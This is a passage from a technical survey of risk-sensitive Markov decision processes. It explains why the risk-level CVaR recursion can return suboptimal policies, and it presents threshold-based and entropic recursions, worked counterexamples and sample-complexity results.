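| Highest over all $w$ | 14 | 0 | −4 |

At $w = 0.6$, the level in $s_1$ is 0.6. Action 1 then has a CVaR of $(0.4\cdot 50 - 0.2\cdot 100)/0.6 = 0$ in that state, the same as action 2, so the expected cost is $0.6\cdot 0 + 0.4\cdot(-10) = -4$. At any other weight, one of the two actions gives an expected cost below $-4$. The recursion therefore returns $-4$, although no policy has a CVaR below 0.

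### The order of the minimum and the maximum

The true problem is to minimise over actions the maximum over weights, and the recursion does this in the opposite order. For any functions $f_a$,

$$\max_w \min_a f_a(w) \;\le\; \min_a \max_w f_a(w),$$

because someone who picks the action after seeing $w$ can do at least as well as someone who must pick it beforehand. The two sides are equal only if there is a saddle point, which is an action and a weight that are best responses to each other. Here there is none. Against action 1 the adversary wants $w = 0.4$, but then the decision maker prefers action 2. Against action 2 the adversary wants $w = 1$, but then the decision maker prefers action 1.

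A policy's CVaR is the worst case over all weights with the policy held fixed, so the decision maker's action in $s_1$ cannot depend on the weight. In the recursion it can, because the action depends on the risk level, which the weight determines.

The Bellman equation for nested risk also has a minimum inside a maximum, since $V(s')$ is the value of the best action in $s'$. The order doesn't matter there because the same action in $s'$ is best whatever factor the adversary gives to $s'$. In the risk-level recursion, the factor also sets the level at which the actions in $s'$ are compared, so the best action can depend on the factor.

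Chow and colleagues move a minimum over policies from inside the maximum to outside it in the induction step of their optimality proof. The update is still a contraction, but its solution can lie below the lowest total-cost CVaR.

A finer grid of levels can't fix this, because $-4$ is the exact solution of the equation. Interpolation with only the levels 0, 0.5 and 1 gives $-5$, and adding levels can raise this to $-4$ at most.

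Randomised actions give a saddle point in many games, but they do not close the gap here. The adversary can give different levels to the two results of the random choice, so the risk of that choice is not the average of the risks of the two actions. If it were, taking action 1 with probability 0.1 would give an expected cost of at most $-4$ at every weight and the gap would vanish, but the true CVaR of this policy is 1.4.

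The recursion is correct when a saddle point exists. In the earlier example where the robot can pay 10 or gamble in state A, state B costs 100, more than any outcome in A. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the worst density therefore gives state A a level of 0.2 whether the robot pays or gambles. Paying is the better action at that level, and the recursion gives 85, the lowest CVaR available.

### When the policy itself is bad

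In the two-action example, the recursion still selects the right action if the program breaks the tie at level 0.6 in favour of action 2. Hau and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which the recursion never selects the right one. Again, a fair coin leads to $s_1$ or $s_2$, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The cost in $s_2$ is $-200$. In $s_1$, action 1 costs 600 with probability 0.25 and $-600$ otherwise, action 2 costs 0, and action 3 costs 100 or $-400$ with equal probability.

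| Weight on $s_1$ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −150 | −125 | −150 |
| 0.5 | −100 | −100 | −50 | −100 |
| 1 | −300 | 0 | −150 | −300 |
| Highest over all weights | 0 | 0 | −50 | −100 |

The recursion gives $-100$ and a policy that takes action 1 or action 2 in $s_1$. Both actions have a true CVaR of 0, while action 3 has a CVaR of $-50$. The recursion never selects action 3 because it isn't the best choice at any single risk level, but it is the only action that does reasonably well against every weight.

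Actions 1 and 2 tie at the chosen weight because the smallest value rises with $w$ while action 2 is best, falls once action 1 is best, and therefore peaks where the two are equal. The adversary thus tends to bring the process to the level at which the decision maker is indifferent, and the recursion then has no basis for choosing between two actions that may have very different total-cost CVaRs.

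Hau and colleagues' policy takes action 1 at the tie. For a planner who starts from $\alpha = 0.3$, the level in $s_1$ is again 0.5, so the policy takes action 1 and has a CVaR of 133, although action 2 never costs more than 0. The loss also has no upper limit. If action 1 costs $M$ or $-M$ instead of 600 or $-600$, with $M > 400$, the recursion still gives $-100$ at $\alpha = 0.5$, but the CVaR of action 1 is $M/4 - 150$, which is 350 at $M = 2{,}000$. Hau and colleagues can make the recursion fail at any level strictly between 0 and 1 by changing $M$ or the probability of $s_2$.

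### EVaR fails and value-at-risk does not

For EVaR, the recursion that Ni and Lai proposed is wrong even when the policy is fixed, as the earlier coin-toss example showed. Hau and colleagues prove that it can underestimate a policy's risk but never overestimate it.

The corrected EVaR formula, in which the adversary divides a divergence budget among the next states, evaluates a fixed policy exactly. It has the same problem as the CVaR recursion once we put a minimum over actions inside it. In the two-action example at $\alpha = 0.5$, the EVaR is about 31 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, but the recursion gives about $-0.3$. The gap is small because the adversary can use most of the budget to reach $s_1$ and still make action 1 unattractive there.

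Value-at-risk escapes because the decision maker, not an adversary, chooses the levels. The probability that the total cost $Z$ exceeds a threshold $z$ is an average over the next states. It is therefore at most $\alpha$ exactly when one can give every next state an allowance $y(s')$ between 0 and 1 such that $\mathbb{P}(Z > z \mid s') \le y(s')$ and the allowances average at most $\alpha$. Hence

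$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{y}\ \max_{s'}\ \mathrm{VaR}_{y(s')}(Z \mid s'), \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s')\,y(s') \le \alpha,$$

where a next state with an allowance of 1 drops out of the maximum. Choosing a policy adds a second minimum in front of the first, and two minima can change places freely. Once the allowances are fixed, the best action in one next state doesn't depend on what happens in the others, so the minimum over actions can also move inside the maximum over $s'$.

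In the two-action example at $\alpha = 0.2$, the allowances of $s_1$ and $s_2$ can add up to 0.4. If $s_1$ gets all of it, action 1's loss of 50, which has probability 0.4 there, no longer counts. The VaR is then $-100$ in $s_1$ and $-10$ in $s_2$, so the overall VaR is the larger of the two, $-10$. Action 2 has a VaR of 0, so the recursion correctly picks action 1 to minimise the VaR, which does not count action 1's loss of 50 on one trip in five.

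*Quantile Markov Decision Process* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) proposed a recursion of this kind, and Hau and colleagues correct a detail in it. A quantile can have a range of possible values. For example, if a cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. The paper's stated objective is one end of this range, but its recursion computes the other. To compute the stated objective, the limit on the average allowance has to be a strict inequality.

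A later paper turns the VaR recursion into a learning algorithm. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, replace the search over allowances with a random draw. After each transition, the program draws a level $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 for the next state. The VaR of a cost at a random level has the same distribution as the cost itself. The VaR at level $\alpha$ of

$$c(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',u,a')$$

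over both random quantities therefore equals the result of the search. A program can estimate it from sampled transitions, without knowing the probabilities. With a known model, one run gives the lowest VaR for every starting level.

This does not solve the problem, even though CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average of the VaRs at all levels below $\alpha$. The lowest VaR at one level may need a different policy from the lowest VaR at another, and nobody can follow both. In the two-action example, averaging the lowest VaRs gives $-6$, which is further from the true value of 0 than the recursion's $-4$.

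### The algorithms affected

Hau and colleagues list other work besides that of Chow and colleagues that relies on the same step. In 2019, Stanko and Macek published a faster version of the algorithm, Chapman and colleagues used the recursion for safety analysis, and Jin and colleagues used it to plan the motion of automated vehicles. In 2021, Rigter and colleagues extended it, without a proof, to problems in which the planner learns the transition probabilities while acting. According to Hau and colleagues, Chapman's group had hinted at the difficulty.

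Ding and Feinberg reduce the CVaR problem to a zero-sum game in which the adversary knows the decision maker's current action, and this helps explain what the recursion computes. In the recursion, the decision maker's next action can also depend on the adversary's weights, because the level records them. The value $-4$ is correct for a game with these rules, but the original problem has no such exchange of moves.

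Their longer paper, *Sequential Optimization of CVaR* (2022), covers weighted sums of a mean and a CVaR, and Hau and colleagues say it is affected too.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024), which appeared after the counterexample, combines CVaR with uncertainty about the model. It still has a theorem that the unique solution of a recursion on states and risk levels equals the lowest risk over all history-dependent policies. Hau and colleagues don't discuss this paper, and its risk measure is not plain CVaR. But a theorem of this form also requires swapping the minimum and the maximum, so it should be checked against the counterexample.

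### Three conditions on the levels

Godbout and Durand (2025) looked for the cause of the failure in policy evaluation. Any policy whose action depends on the state and the risk level, together with a starting level, determines what the decision maker does after every history, so its total cost has a true CVaR. The recursion also assigns the policy a value, and they call the difference between the two the CVaR evaluation gap.

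The true CVaR is the maximum expected cost over permitted densities on whole trajectories, while the recursion maximises expected cost over collections of one-step densities. Multiplying the one-step densities along each path gives a permitted density on trajectories with the same expected cost, so the recursion's value can never exceed the true CVaR. It is lower when no collection of one-step densities produces a trajectory density that attains the true CVaR.

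To test this, take a worst density $\Xi$ for the policy's actual behaviour and try to assign a level to every history. The assignment must satisfy three conditions:

1. The level starts at $\alpha$ and ends at $\alpha$ times the value of $\Xi$ for the complete trajectory.
2. At every step, the average of the next levels equals the current level.
3. At the assigned level, the policy takes the action that the decision maker really took.

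Godbout and Durand prove that the gap is zero exactly when some worst density on trajectories allows an assignment that meets all three conditions.

The policy from the three-action example fails this test. Suppose it takes action 2 in $s_1$ at levels up to 0.5 and action 1 above. From $\alpha = 0.5$ the recursion leaves the level at 0.5, so the policy takes action 2, and a trip costs 0 through $s_1$ or $-200$ through $s_2$. The worst half of all trips goes through $s_1$, so the worst density is 2 on those trips and 0 on the others. By the first two conditions, the level in $s_1$ must then be 1. At level 1 the policy takes action 1, but those trips used action 2, so no assignment exists and the gap is 100.

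If the action doesn't depend on the risk level, the third condition holds automatically, and the decomposition theorem gives levels that meet the other two. The recursion therefore evaluates ordinary Markov policies correctly.

The recursion can also give the correct value for a policy that depends on the level. Suppose that in the same problem a policy takes action 3 at levels of 0.5 and above, and action 2 below. Starting from level 0.5, it takes action 3, and the worst density is 2 on trips that cost 100, 0 on trips that cost $-400$ and 1 on trips through $s_2$. The level in $s_1$ is then 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, and the policy does take action 3 at that level. The recursion gives this policy its true CVaR of $-50$, the lowest possible. Value iteration still doesn't return it, because the recursion gives another policy a false value of $-100$, which is lower.

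### Why one policy can't serve every starting level

Godbout and Durand prove that, in general, no single policy on states and levels works for every starting level, whatever algorithm computes it. One run of the 2015 algorithm had seemed to produce such a policy. Their proof reuses the three-action example. For each of three starting levels, the table shows the true total-cost CVaR of each action and the level in $s_1$ implied by the best action's worst density.

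| Starting level $\alpha$ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best action | Level in $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −133 | −67 | −100 | 1 | 0.5 |

For example, at $\alpha = 0.75$ with action 1, the worst three quarters of trips consist of all the trips that cost 600 (probability 0.125), all the trips through $s_2$ (0.5) and a third of those that cost $-600$ (0.125). So half of the trips through $s_1$ are in the tail. The same is true at $\alpha = 0.25$ with action 2 and at $\alpha = 0.5$ with action 3.

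A planner who knows only the state and the level sees $s_1$ and 0.5 in all three cases, but would have to take a different action in each. The conflict also arises at other levels, because action 2 is best below 0.375, action 3 from 0.375 to 0.6875, and action 1 above 0.6875, and the implied levels in $s_1$ overlap over wide ranges.

The level alone therefore doesn't contain enough information, because it gives the share of trips from here that end up in the tail but not how costly a trip has to be to count as part of it. That threshold is 0 for the planner who starts at 0.25, $-200$ for the one who starts at 0.5, and $-600$ for the one who starts at 0.75. Storing the starting level as well would remove the conflict, but each starting level would then need its own policy. Godbout and Durand recommend training policies for specific levels, which the methods that track the accumulated cost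 also require.

### What remains usable

The recursion's value is a lower bound on the total-cost CVaR of every policy, even on a coarse grid. This gives a simple check on any policy, including the one that value iteration returns:

1. Run value iteration to convergence and note the value at the starting state and level.
2. Simulate the policy many times and average the worst $\alpha$ share of the total costs.
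3. Subtract the value from the simulated CVaR. Apart from sampling error, the policy's CVaR is above the lowest possible one by at most this difference.

In the two-action example, the bound is $-4$ and action 2 has a CVaR of 0, so no other policy can improve on it by more than 4. In the three-action example, the difference between the policy's CVaR and the bound is 100, while the true loss is 50. If the difference is zero, the policy is optimal. A large difference can come from a poor policy or a loose bound, so the policy needs further checking before it can be trusted.

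It isn't known how common large gaps are in practical problems. Both counterexamples are small and deliberately constructed. Godbout and Durand also leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a counterpart that depends on the state and the level and has no evaluation gap. They still find the approach attractive because the level is bounded, and hope for exact algorithms that target one starting level.

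They also suggest a way to detect a gap without first finding the worst density on trajectories. Several level-dependent policies can behave identically from a given start, in which case they have the same true CVaR. The recursion never overstates the true CVaR, so if at least one of these policies is known to have no gap, the highest of their recursion values is the true one. In the three-action example, the policy that always takes action 2 and the policy that switches to action 1 above level 0.5 behave identically from $\alpha = 0.5$. Both have a true CVaR of 0, but the recursion gives 0 for the first and $-100$ for the second.

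## Which recursions do find the best policy for the total cost?

The risk-level recursion goes wrong because it puts a minimum over actions inside a maximum over densities. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula writes CVaR as a minimum instead, and two minimisations can always change places:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\pi \min_t \Big\{ t + \tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(Z-t,0)\big] \Big\} = \min_t \Big\{ t + \tfrac1\alpha \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(Z-t,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

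For a fixed threshold $t$, the inner problem is to find the policy that minimises the expected excess of the total cost over $t$. Because this objective is an expectation, ordinary dynamic programming can minimise it once the state also records how much of the threshold is left. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) works out this method.

### The threshold recursion

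Let $W(s,t)$ be the lowest expected excess over $t$ when the process starts in state $s$. If the first step costs $c$ and the remaining steps cost $Z'$, the total is $c + \gamma Z'$, and

$$\max(c + \gamma Z' - t,\,0) = \gamma \max\Big(Z' - \frac{t-c}{\gamma},\,0\Big).$$

So the excess over $t$ is $\gamma$ times the excess of the remaining cost over a new threshold $(t-c)/\gamma$, which gives

$$W(s,t) = \min_a\ \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\; W\Big(s',\, \frac{t - c(s,a)}{\gamma}\Big),$$

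with $W(s,t) = \max(-t,0)$ once the process has stopped. To plan with it:

1. Compute $W$ for every state and threshold.
2. Find the $t$ that minimises $t + W(s_0,t)/\alpha$ for the starting state $s_0$.
3. Start with that threshold, take the minimising action in each state, and update the threshold after every cost.

Bäuerle and Ott prove that no history-dependent policy does better. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the best action depends only on the state and the current threshold.

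If costs are never negative, the policy needs a table only for thresholds between zero and the highest possible total. Once the threshold falls below zero, the trip is certain to exceed it, so every further cost counts in full and the planner minimises the expected cost. If the threshold is above the highest possible total, the excess is zero and all actions tie.

In the two-action counterexample at $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold recursion picks action 2 for any $t$ between $-10$ and 0 and returns the correct CVaR of 0. Hau and colleagues note that their counterexample doesn't affect recursions that track the accumulated cost.

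In the three-action example, the planners who start from levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 have the same level in $s_1$ but different thresholds. For each planner, the correct action there is the one with the lowest expected excess over their threshold.

| Starting level | Best threshold | Excess, action 1 | Excess, action 2 | Excess, action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | −200 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
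| 0.75 | −600 | 300 | 600 | 450 |

All three planners can therefore use the same table of $W$. It gives action 1 for thresholds below $-400$, action 3 for thresholds from $-400$ to $-100$, and action 2 for thresholds above $-100$.

### Searching for the threshold

The function $h(t) = t + W(s_0,t)/\alpha$ is generally not convex, so a search that only moves downhill can stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Bäuerle and Ott call the computation "quite hard", since each trial threshold requires solving a decision problem. In their example, a gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, choosing the stake each time and winning with probability 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.877$ the gambler should stake everything in every game, which leaves either 160 or nothing at the end. At $\alpha = 0.508$ a more careful policy leaves an average of about 12 in the worst 51% of cases, where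 the all-in policy leaves nothing. At $\alpha = 0.025$ the gambler should never bet. Finding each policy requires searching over thresholds between 0 and 400.

Because $W$ never increases with $t$, moving from the best threshold up to the next grid point raises $h$ by at most the grid spacing. For the gambler, a grid with spacing 1 therefore finds the lowest CVaR to within 1, for any $\alpha$.

For any trial threshold $t$, $h(t)$ is an upper bound on the CVaR of the policy that the recursion finds. The risk-level recursion gives a lower bound on the CVaR of every policy, so running both recursions gives an upper and a lower bound on the optimal CVaR.

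*Controlled Markov Decision Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (Uğurlu, 2016) fixes the threshold in advance at the VaR of a reference policy instead of searching for it. The resulting policy has a CVaR no higher than the reference policy's, but it may not be the best one. In the three-action example at $\alpha = 0.25$, taking action 3 as the reference policy gives a threshold of $-200$, at which action 3 is again the best choice, even though its CVaR is 100 and action 2's is 0.

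One can also use the threshold itself to express risk aversion. Bäuerle and Ott note that the plan is then time consistent, since the remaining policy is always optimal for the updated threshold. They add that, under some assumptions, the policy also minimises CVaR at some level. Uğurlu doubts this, and an example with a single choice among three actions supports the doubt. Action A costs 2 for certain, B costs 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and D costs 3 with probability 0.3 and 0.6 otherwise. At a threshold of 1 the expected excesses are 1, 0.9 and 0.6, so the planner picks D. But D never has the lowest CVaR, because A has a lower CVaR than D at levels up to 0.5 and B has a lower one from there on.

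*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that problems need no extra state when the only decision is when to stop and collect a payoff. The payoff depends only on the state and time at which we stop, so for a fixed threshold the best decision depends only on the current state and time. The same reasoning applies whenever the state and the step number determine the cost so far.

### A table that shrinks to zero

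With an infinite horizon, the recursion for $W$ also has a wrong solution, as *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes. The recursion contains no cost term, because costs enter only through the threshold, so the function that is zero everywhere satisfies it. That function is the only bounded solution, because the right-hand side is a contraction. The true $W$ is unbounded and grows like $-t$ as $t$ becomes very negative.

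Bäuerle and Ott avoid this problem by restricting the recursion to functions that, for each state, equal a constant minus $t$ when $t$ is negative. Value iteration that starts from $\max(-t,0)$ stays in this class and converges to the right answer. But a program that starts from a table of zeros never changes it. If a program stores a finite range of thresholds and moves any threshold outside the range to the nearest end, its values shrink to zero from any starting point, and all actions end up tied.

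The remedy is to subtract the part that grows. Let $U(s,t) = W(s,t) - \max(-t,0)$. Substituting this into the recursion gives

$$U(s,t) = \min_a \Big\{ \max(c-t,0) - \max(-t,0) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,U\Big(s',\frac{t-c}{\gamma}\Big)\Big\}, \qquad c = c(s,a).$$

For non-negative costs, the threshold in the new cost term works like an insurance deductible. If the threshold is 3 and three undiscounted steps cost 2 each, the planner is charged 0, then 1, then 2, which adds up to 3, the excess over the threshold. $U$ is bounded by the highest possible total cost, and value iteration converges to $U$ from any bounded starting point. Muni and colleagues stress a second benefit, that learning programs get a signal at every step instead of only at the end.

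They store $U$ on an evenly spaced grid of thresholds. Rounding every threshold down overstates the cost, and rounding up understates it, so two runs enclose the true optimum. With spacing $\Delta$, each computed CVaR is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose that steps cost between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. Guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.1 then requires 18,000 thresholds per state, whereas Chow and colleagues used 21 risk levels per state. The figure of 18,000 is a worst-case bound, but the threshold recursion still needs far more memory.

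One table of $U$ is enough to find the best policy for each risk level $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ appears only in the final search over $t$ and only that search has to be repeated. The older objection that the method needs a full optimisation for each level therefore applies only to programs that solve for one threshold at a time.

### Learning the total-cost risk from samples

For a given threshold the problem is risk-neutral, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased update. Nested CVaR needs an extra variable to allow this. One transition can also update every threshold for that state and action, because the next threshold can be calculated from the current one and the observed cost. Muni and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these updates converges to the solution on the grid if it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

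The test used a map where each step costs 1 and entering a crater costs 10. With 5,000 thresholds, Q-learning and value iteration produced nearly the same policies across levels $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1. The policies differed slightly for $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer route.

Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, extend the method to every risk measure of the form $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}[f_\theta(Z)]$. If $x$ is the cost so far, they charge $f_\theta(x+c) - f_\theta(x)$ for a step that costs $c$. These charges add up to $f_\theta(Z) - f_\theta(0)$. For a process with $T$ steps that cost between 0 and 1 each, and a simulator that can draw next states for any state and action, the number of samples that guarantees an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ is, up to logarithmic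 factors,

$$\frac{SA\,T^3L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ to evaluate a policy}, \qquad \frac{SA\,T^4L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ to find a nearly optimal one},$$

where $S$ and $A$ count states and actions and $L$ is the steepest slope of $f_\theta$. The first bound assumes that the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the cost so far. Without this assumption, the proof costs another factor of $S$.

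For CVaR, $L = 1/\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the general bound is 400 times the bound for the mean. The bound of Deng and colleagues for nested CVaR has the same powers, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $T$. Judged by these bounds, learning the total-cost CVaR with a simulator is no harder than learning the nested CVaR.

Chávez and Li also identify risk measures that can't be estimated from any reasonable number of samples. If the envelope limits the average of a function $\phi(\xi)$, that function has to grow faster than $\xi$ for estimation to be practical. CVaR and EVaR meet this condition, but the total variation distance, with $\phi(\xi) = |\xi-1|/2$, doesn't. Under a total variation limit of 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to about 0.1, but can't raise it at all if the disaster is impossible. A learner would need billions of draws to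 tell the two cases apart.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies the threshold recursion to a setting where the program never observes a cost. After each episode, a person says whether the program's trajectory was better than a fixed reference trajectory, and an adversary may flip up to $C$ of these answers over $K$ episodes. The program estimates the reward of each step as a weighted sum of $d$ known features. It gives less weight to comparisons in feature directions where its estimate is still uncertain, because a false answer does the most damage there. It then plans for the CVaR of the total and updates the threshold with its estimated rewards.

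If the transition probabilities are known, the total shortfall from the best CVaR is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} + \frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

where $\kappa$ is a lower bound on how strongly a difference in reward affects the answers. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the first term is 4.5 times as large as for the mean and the second 20 times. Ordinary noise spreads over all trajectories, but false answers can concentrate on the worst ones, which the envelope weights by up to $1/\alpha$. In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighting reduced the shortfall compared with an unweighted version.

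Learning the transitions as well adds a term that grows only as $1/\alpha$, because the cap on total cost applies to the whole trajectory. The bounds for nested CVaR without a simulator grow much faster.

### EVaR through the entropic risk measure

EVaR is also a minimum, over the parameter $\theta$ of the entropic risk measure $\rho_\theta(Z) = \tfrac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta Z}]$, so the same exchange works:

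$$\min_\pi \mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{ \tfrac1\theta\log\tfrac1\alpha + \min_\pi \rho_\theta(Z) \Big\}.$$

The inner problem needs no record of past costs, because the entropic measure of a total splits exactly into steps. Discounting complicates this slightly. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, solve the problem with the identity $\rho_\theta(\gamma Z) = \gamma\rho_{\gamma\theta}(Z)$, which moves the discount factor out of the measure at the price of a smaller $\theta$. With $V_k(s)$ for the value of state $s$ at step $k$, the recursion is

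$$V_k(s) = \min_a\Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{\theta\gamma^{k+1}}\big(V_{k+1}(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

The best policy depends only on the state and the step number. With an infinite horizon, $\theta\gamma^k$ shrinks towards zero, so the planner can switch to the risk-neutral policy after enough steps. If $\gamma = 0.9$, $\theta = 1$ and all totals lie between 0 and 10, switching after 34 steps raises the entropic risk by at most 0.01.

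The planner must still search over $\theta$. In the two-action counterexample at $\alpha = 0.5$, the planner picks action 1 at $\theta = 0.01$, with a bound of 57.9, and action 2 at $\theta = 0.5$, with a bound of 0.013. The true EVaR of action 2 is 0, which its bound approaches as $\theta$ grows but never reaches.

*Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) drops discounting and assumes instead that the process ends with probability one under every stationary policy. A stationary policy, which does not depend on the step number, is then optimal for EVaR. The chain that costs 1 per step and ends after each step with probability 0.5 has an infinite nested CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, but its total cost has a CVaR of 5.25 and an EVaR of about 7.6. The entropic risk can still be infinite for some $\theta$, here for $\theta \geq \log 2$, but the search over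 $\theta$ avoids these values.

Su and colleagues also warn against using a discount factor to stand for the chance that a process ends, a common practice in risk-neutral planning. If the chain never ended and the planner discounted by 0.5, the mean total would still be 2, but the total would be certain, so every coherent measure would give 2.

How well EVaR substitutes for CVaR depends on the distribution of the total cost. For a normally distributed total at $\alpha = 0.2$, EVaR is 1.79 standard deviations above the mean and CVaR is 1.40, which supports the claim by Su and colleagues that EVaR closely approximates CVaR at the same level. For the robot's shortcut, which has a rare, high-cost crash, EVaR is 86.8 and CVaR is only 55. A low EVaR still guarantees a CVaR at least as low.

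The table compares the recursions for problems with finitely many states and actions.

| Recursion | What it minimises | Extra state | Is the policy optimal for that objective? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR | Nested risk | None | Yes | One per risk level |
| Risk-level | Meant for the CVaR of the total cost | Current risk level, between 0 and 1 | Not in general, though the recursion evaluates a fixed Markov policy exactly | One for all levels, but without a guarantee |
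| Threshold | CVaR of the total cost | Remaining threshold, whose range grows with the possible total | Yes, apart from the error of the grid | One for all levels, then a search over $t$ for each level |
| Entropic, fixed $\theta$ | Entropic risk of the total cost | Step number if costs are discounted, otherwise none | Yes | One per $\theta$ |
| Entropic with a search over $\theta$ | EVaR of the total cost | Same as for fixed $\theta$ | Yes, apart from the error of the search | One per trial $\theta$, reusable for other levels |
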